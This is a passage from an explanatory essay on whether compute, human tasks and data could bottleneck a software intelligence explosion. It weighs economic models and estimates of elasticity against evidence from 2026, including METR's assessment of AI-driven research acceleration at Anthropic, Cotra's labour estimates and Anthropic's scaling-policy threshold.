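The growth models above count only labour as research effort, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays the same, each can run fewer experiments, and the loop might stall even with r above 1.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, a company that minimises its costs changes the ratio in which it uses them by σ%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of compute can make up for it with more thought, for example by choosing its experiments better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits the rate of progress.

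The usual formula combines labour L and experimental compute K into research effort F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ reflects how much compute matters compared with labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers adds AI until it has the equivalent of 100,000, but buys no more chips. If labour and compute were perfect substitutes with equal weights, research effort would rise about fiftyfold. If every researcher needed a fixed amount of compute to contribute, 99,000 of them would have nothing to do, and effort would not rise. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level, also with equal weights.

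| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Critics at Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. According to Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates from the wider economy imply that research could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast, however many AI researchers a company had. Those limits assume that compute and labour have equal weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, the limit for a σ of 0.7 would fall from 5 times as fast to about 2.6 times.

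In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what a software explosion requires in each case. As before, λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must be larger than β.
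- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.

They consider the third condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. The second condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. If σ is 1, this share cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates of r for AI software below 1.

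These conditions describe long-run growth, and the next year or two could look quite different. With a σ of 0.9, the loop eventually stalls, but before it does, 10,000 times the labour would make research about 32 times as fast. A compute bottleneck rules out a very fast year only if σ is well below 1 or the company starts with too little labour to get near the limit.

### What AI companies' spending shows

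Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they could replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and compute use.

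The first specification compares compute per employee with the relative price of labour and compute. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck. At that value, when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second specification replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments get more expensive as the models grow. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

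The same purchases can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose chips halve in price while pay stays the same, and a company buys six times as much compute per researcher. Its compute spending per researcher triples even though compute is cheaper, which looks like compute easily replacing researchers. But if its largest model also takes six times as much compute to train, a full-size experiment costs three times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these per researcher, which makes experiments look like an input it can't do without.

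Both estimates have serious problems. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant throughout the data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

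The first estimate uses better data but may leave something out. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of companies' training runs should not change σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. Calculating compute prices another way lowered the first specification's σ to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where their own conditions make an explosion implausible. Even so, the bottleneck would be weak, because with equal weights research could still become roughly 300 times as fast.

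### Whether small experiments are enough

The two specifications differ in what they assume researchers need compute for. In one, experiments on models of some fixed ability are enough. When software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many of these experiments, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the loop speeds up if r is above 1.

If experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, more efficient software doesn't let the company run more of them, because it makes the best model more powerful as well as each experiment. Labour then grows while the number of full-size experiments stays the same, so σ matters a great deal.

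A company could escape this limit by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a run with a thousandth of the compute, they can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-time gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the gain has to keep growing, with AI researchers predicting full-size results from ever smaller trials.

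Some evidence suggests that small experiments can produce methods used in leading AI models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the new methods in two leading language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these methods required less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. By that measure, a single well-equipped academic group could have developed many of them.

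Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also found that some of the most valuable methods bring only modest gains in small models, so researchers may not recognise them until they have used a lot of compute. Companies with the largest models have seen their efficiency rise by a factor of tens of thousands, while builders of small models have gained far less. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a crux of the debate about a software explosion, and his team found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm.

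Davidson's reply relies on the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-full-size experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence about a loop with a fixed stock of chips, because if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from methods that produced gains only because training runs kept growing. But companies looked for such methods when they expected more compute every year, and they might find different ones if they expected no increase.

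He also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research:

- The studies mostly cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- They measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best.
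- Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of σ rise towards 1. AI researchers might manage that in days or weeks.
- A factory can't learn much from a miniature washing machine, while AI researchers can stop a bad experiment early, design a better one or improve a model's tools without retraining it.

Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, so limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software gains alone raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. The second and fourth points weaken comparisons with manufacturing the most, but they rest on judgement about what AI researchers could do, which nobody has measured.

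Ho and Whitfill propose directly measuring how much limited compute slows AI research. A company or university could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful methods they find, or test how well methods from small training runs carry over to large ones. Tests at the scale of the best models would require as much compute as training those models, so only a few companies could run them.

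### Tasks that stay with people

Human labour can also be the scarce input. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project almost instantly, the tasks left to people would take nearly all the project's time, and a faster AI would save almost no more, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how activities that don't become more productive come to account for most of the cost.

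Models of the loop that start from full automation leave this out. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that they also treat quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks).

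How much AI speeds up research depends on both its efficiency and the share of tasks it can do. If AI becomes very efficient but can do only half the tasks, the people doing the other half limit the pace. If it can do 99% of the tasks but the company's chips can run only enough AI to match the labour of its human staff, total labour doubles, so research effort can at most double.

In the model, better software shrinks the share of tasks left to people and makes AI more efficient on the others. Let μ be the percentage by which the human share shrinks when the level of AI technology rises by 1%, and η the percentage by which efficiency rises. An explosion then requires both of the following:

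- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

σ measures how far one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines how fast the loop speeds up or slows down.

He used growth rates to estimate how much research improves efficiency. The compute AI needs for a given task has recently fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, which is barely enough to sustain acceleration.

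He measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. That gives capability returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of his inputs. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, which produced an explosion. He cautions that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy data about the past. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

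The high estimate for capability depends on METR's tasks being a fair sample of AI research. They are software and research tasks with measured completion times, and real research probably includes more long projects, such as choosing a direction and following it for a year. But if the other inputs keep their central values, capability returns stay at about 1.4 even with his lowest value for how quickly longer horizons automate the remaining work. So the finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust than the 49% figure.

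Estimates of efficiency progress, by contrast, vary about tenfold. One of the four estimates Tadepalli combines comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at any scale. If an explosion with fixed chips could rely only on those changes, efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and the loop would fizzle. This reading is pessimistic because the figures concern the computing power needed to train models, while Tadepalli's efficiency returns depend on the computing power needed to run them.

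Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments. Its compute only runs AI researchers, so the 49% applies to a world in which those researchers never wait for chips to test their ideas. In the other direction, the model treats an AI with far better judgement than any person about what to study as only a more efficient AI.

### Data and feedback from the world

Computing power and labour are of little use without training data. Internet text may soon grow too slowly to sustain the present pace of AI progress, so companies increasingly use AI to generate training data.

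Training a model on AI-generated data works well where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves one hard mathematics problem in fifty. A company can have it attempt a million such problems, check the results automatically and train the next model on the 20,000 correct solutions. Without a check, 98% of the new data would be wrong. Companies also build simulated environments in which a model practises a task and earns points for success. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which was possible because a computer can use the rules to determine who has won.

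It works less well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, told Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that this would slow even the automation of AI research. Much of the knowledge needed to run huge computing clusters or choose a promising research direction exists only in researchers' heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, a company would need months of recordings to begin, and its first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

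Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, reports a similar shortage of experts. To teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, the company needs to hire people who are very good at writing such instructions, and there are few of them.

Davidson expects better learning methods to remove most of the data problem. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed vastly more data, which suggests that much more efficient learning methods must be possible. An AI that found such a method could learn law or medicine from much less data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress already lets models get more out of the same data.

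The driving comparison shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would find out how to do it within months. Reed thinks an automated researcher would be worst at inventing a new approach to learning. His argument about missing data is strongest for work in the physical world. In AI research, a company can often create the feedback it needs by training a model and measuring the result, so for much of this work the supply of data depends on how many experiments the company has the compute to run.

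### Loosemore and Goertzel's answers from 2012

Proponents of an intelligence explosion answered such objections well before anyone could test them on AI companies. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2012) replied to possible bottlenecks that the futurist Anders Sandberg had posted to an email list. These bottlenecks included slow experiments, complex software, scarce hardware and limits on how fast machines can exchange information. Their argument starts from a human-level AI that understands its own design.

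Loosemore and Goertzel doubted that slow experiments would hold back the self-improvement loop. Research laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists at exactly the point where experiments could go no faster. More scientists would presumably find quicker ways to experiment, and so would AI.

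People do keep inventing faster experiments, so the argument is reasonable but incomplete. A shortage of both researchers and compute needn't be a coincidence, because a company that minimises its costs spends on each until an extra dollar brings the same benefit from either. It should therefore normally want more of both. If it then gets unlimited researchers for free, compute can become the constraint quite soon.

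On complex software, they answered more simply that an AI that couldn't improve its own program could move to faster hardware, and they thought a thousandfold increase in speed would be an explosion by itself. This doesn't help a loop that has to run on existing chips. On communication, they replied that researchers can divide most problems into separate parts, and that signals in the brain travel so slowly that electronics could greatly improve on them.

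They took hardware more seriously. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. That would slow the early stages, because much of an intelligence explosion's power would come from copying a trained expert. This shortage now looks less likely, because Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

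Their conclusion was also weaker than the word "explosion" suggests. They meant a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, even if it took a century. Peter Bishop, a futurist whose reply appeared with the chapter, complained that they never said how fast an explosive rate would be. A century would leave plenty of time to wait for experiments, so their answers do little to support a takeoff within days or even a few years.

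## What AI systems show so far

The objection's third step is that no AI system today improves at close to the rate a near-instant takeoff requires. For years, outsiders could judge this claim only from public benchmarks and what AI companies chose to disclose. In 2026, outside researchers also saw some of one company's internal data.

### Signs that the loop is weak

In September 2026 Naam estimated that the improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects that AI will eventually be able to improve itself without people, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects diminishing returns to continue.

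His most direct evidence is OpenAI's published data on how often its models complete real research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the period's average.

An AI doing research alone would have to complete many such tasks in a row. If it has an 86% chance of succeeding at each of twenty short tasks, it will complete all twenty only about 5% of the time. An AI that can notice its mistakes and try again would do better, but the calculation shows why an AI can do well on short tasks and still be far from working autonomously.

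The lack of improvement by July is harder to interpret, because the success rate could have stayed flat while the models improved if OpenAI's staff gave them harder work. Anthropic's figures also show heavy use and little independence. According to Naam, Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research and development tasks but complete none autonomously.

Cunningham and colleagues had published a higher estimate in July. They estimated that the loop had about 60% of the strength it would need for a self-sustaining acceleration, and that it was getting stronger. The two calculations use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the gap matters because a loop at 60% could become self-sustaining within a few generations of models, while one at 10% would need a much larger change.

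### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were already speeding up AI research substantially, models would probably be improving faster than they used to. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had driven the change.

Such results can depend on how one builds the data. Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress even if ability rises as steadily as before. Epoch AI therefore built its data in four ways. One version included only models that set a new record, while another drew a line between successive records to give a value for every day. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each version, starting with a constant rate of progress, and its main conclusions held for all four.

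But AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than the improvement loop. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' compute.

As a hypothetical example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. A company can therefore expand a new kind of training very quickly at first, and progress speeds up for a while even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Epoch AI's result is therefore weak evidence about the self-improvement loop.

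The same growth rate gives a direct test of the objection's third step. At tenfold a year, task length grows a thousandfold in three years. Growing that much in one day would require a pace about 1,100 times as fast. No published measurement of an AI system comes close to that pace, so the critics are right about a takeoff in a day. But a thousandfold gain in one year would require only three times the present pace. These factors are only illustrative, because a thousand times the task length may not mean a thousand times the ability. They do suggest that present data rule out the fastest scenarios much more firmly than the ones most people now defend.

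### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far on one company's self-improvement loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

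Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence for the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

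Anthropic itself had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Including them matters because the public models alone also fit another account, which Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which ability jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept rising at the old rate.

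Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumptions matter because they determine how many points a hard task is worth compared with an easy one. If recent models mostly gained by solving hard tasks, giving those tasks more weight makes recent progress look faster.

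The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so part of the acceleration could be an illusion. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so 1.4 could understate the acceleration at Anthropic. Because the range extends down to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, the public data alone give only moderate support for a doubling.

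METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Taken literally, if Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate and 80% of the increase was due to AI, it would have been improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

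The interviews show why METR was so unsure of this figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now ran far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. AI still contributed mostly by assisting people. It could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

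METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This is the best available check on the theories about compute bottlenecks. But METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it had little confidence in its final conclusion. A year without a bottleneck would also fit Davidson's view that limited compute would do little to slow an explosion at first but could stop it later.

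Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

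METR's judgement is more credible because its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration and changed its mind after seeing private data. Still, the assessment covers one company, and its figures mostly concern tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI is weaker at choosing which problem to study, which is also harder to score.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

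If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because of more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to supply the whole acceleration, so it has to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
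2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of compute doesn't speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the gain in labour may have to be about tenfold.

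Cotra's tenfold gain is equivalent to each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, and so living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten would achieve less than one such researcher, since its members would have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition earlier in 2026 to examine reports of a fourfold gain at Anthropic, and judged even that very unlikely.

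Cotra's method is sound, but its result depends heavily on the inputs. The table repeats the first two steps with different inputs, on the assumption that compute and algorithms each supplied half of earlier progress. It omits the third step, which would raise every figure.

| Overall pace compared with before | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Algorithmic progress due to AI | Labour gain needed, equal weights | Labour gain needed if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
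|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | All | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 2.4 times | 6 times | 15 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 1.1 times | 80% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Under METR's main estimate, researchers need to be about six times as fast even before ideas get harder to find, but less than three times as fast is enough under the estimate that includes other companies' models. The tenfold figure is therefore possible, but METR didn't measure it.

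Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees fairly well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's output is different from a gain for the whole company.

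An earlier survey suggests how such answers can mislead. In May, METR (2026) reported that participants thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. If the people surveyed at Anthropic exaggerated in the same proportion, the figure of 12 would fall to between about 5.6 and 8. METR's participants also had reasons to exaggerate, so even the lower figure may be too high.

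In another indirect estimate, METR (2026) used Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in code output to work out in July how much faster its researchers could have become. If code is a poor substitute for their other work, researchers who code faster soon spend most of their time on that other work, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, a much smaller speedup in coding could produce the same increase. METR concluded that researchers were plausibly more than twice as fast overall. This supports a substantial gain but falls far short of establishing a tenfold one.

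Cotra's larger conclusion is that the gains could compound. Better models would help researchers build the next models sooner, and a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But her own model gives a reason for caution. With the assumptions in the table's first row, doubling the pace of progress requires nine times the labour, and doubling it again requires 49 times the original amount. AI therefore has to multiply labour by more than five for the second doubling, and by more still if ideas get harder to find. Compounding depends on whether better models can raise labour that quickly. The polls are some evidence that they might, since self-reported productivity doubled within months, but Slack polls are a weak basis for a one-year forecast.

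Sceptics objected to both the evidence and the explanation. In Hyperdimensional, Ball mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who had commented in a personal capacity. He reports objections that Anthropic's redactions left the public version without enough empirical rigour, and that Anthropic's progress seems to depend on compute spending that is growing even faster. Garicano and Imas had likewise found that each unit of AI progress required increasing research spending.

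The complaint about rigour is fair, and nobody can answer it without the redacted data. METR's finding on training compute only partly answers the complaint about spending, since Anthropic also uses a great deal of compute to run its models. But running more AI researchers is one of the ways an improvement loop is supposed to work. If Anthropic's faster progress came from running many more of them, AI did help to build better AI, but the acceleration would last only as long as the company's spending kept growing.

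### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* dates the events in its scenario, so people can compare them with what has happened. Mowshowitz thinks research at Anthropic is speeding up several months earlier than the scenario predicted, while Naam thinks OpenAI's research data show that reality is well behind the scenario. They are looking at different parts of the forecast.

According to Naam, the scenario implied that by July 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours. METR measured three hours for an early version of Mythos. Task lengths for later models have to be estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where every five extra points correspond to roughly a doubling of task length. Using this rule, Naam put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about four hours and GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach users in September, at about 11.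 If the rule holds, AI reached the 11-hour level about two months later than the scenario implied.

OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes for its own research tasks is 44 times shorter. Naam acknowledges that these tasks differ from METR's, so the gap doesn't show that the scenario was wrong by a factor of 44. It is better evidence that benchmark tasks are much easier than real research, because they come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while a researcher often has to work out what to do and whether it worked.

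A company can double its pace with AI that fails at long tasks if people choose the work and correct its mistakes, so Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right about 2026. The next part of the scenario is more demanding because AI takes over the research itself. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic's figure for research tasks that AI completes autonomously was still zero, so the data are very little help in predicting how quickly that figure will rise once it starts to.

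### Anthropic's threshold and its plans for 2027

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the acceleration, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically sped up. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the change.

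In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and acknowledging that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

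The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It mattered only because the policy attaches consequences to a particular number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

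Anthropic changed its position within days of the assessment. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. On 10 November it told prospective investors that the company had met it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible, but the announcement adds little evidence about how strong the loop already is, because it rests mainly on a forecast.

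McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the following weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with some plans for slowing down. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, because he thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor.

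These waits would directly lengthen the generation time. If nothing else changed, a 14-day wait would add less than five months over ten turns of the loop, and a 90-day wait would add about two and a half years. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the company itself decides which research is exempt as safety work. That is a serious weakness in a voluntary rule, though it would matter less if the law required outside inspectors.

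### What a weak loop today implies about a later one

Even if Naam is right that today's loop is far too weak to sustain itself, it may not stay that way, because a loop can have a threshold above which it becomes self-sustaining.

Fermi's reactor had a threshold at k = 1, where k is the number of new neutrons per neutron. Below that, the pile could only amplify neutrons from another source. Each outside neutron led to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself, which is two when k is 0.5, ten when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. Someone who measured k at 0.5 could correctly conclude that the pile couldn't sustain a reaction, but a larger pile of the same materials could.

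Automating research can have a similar effect. If AI does some fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 98% to 99%. This is Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to predict disappointing gains, but it also implies that gains can arrive very quickly once people have hardly any work left.

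One should therefore expect a weak loop while people still do an important part of the research, even if full automation would produce a strong one. This makes the critics' inference from present to future systems much less secure.

Sceptics can answer that a threshold matters only if it can be reached. A pile of ordinary bricks never sustains a chain reaction, however large it gets. AI research might likewise never reach its threshold if returns diminish steeply enough, or if limited compute prevents a fully automated workforce from achieving much more than a partly automated one.

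They can also say that the last few tasks will probably be the hardest to automate. The formula gives the speed a company gains by going from 98% to 99% automation, but not how long that step takes. If AI needs ten years to learn to choose research directions well, the final doubling will take ten years, and people will have plenty of time to anticipate it.

People who expect a threshold should also be able to say where it is. As Fermi's team added layers to the pile, they measured the neutrons and could predict roughly which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. AI researchers don't yet have a theory that allows such predictions, but they have some candidate measures. One is the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which Cunningham and colleagues have estimated a threshold. Another is the length of research task that AI can complete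 without help.

How much a weak self-improvement loop now counts against a strong one later also depends on when the explosion is predicted to happen. The abilities of OpenAI's models in July 2026 give little reason to doubt a forecast for 2035. But someone who expects an explosion in 2027 should expect these measurements to be rising quickly already, and could reasonably lower their estimate of its likelihood if the measurements stay flat through the next few generations of models.

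Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, the self-improvement loop strengthened faster than he and METR's own team had thought likely. A critic can still reply that one doubling of the pace is very different from a rate that keeps rising, and that one year of noisy scores from a single company isn't enough to tell them apart.
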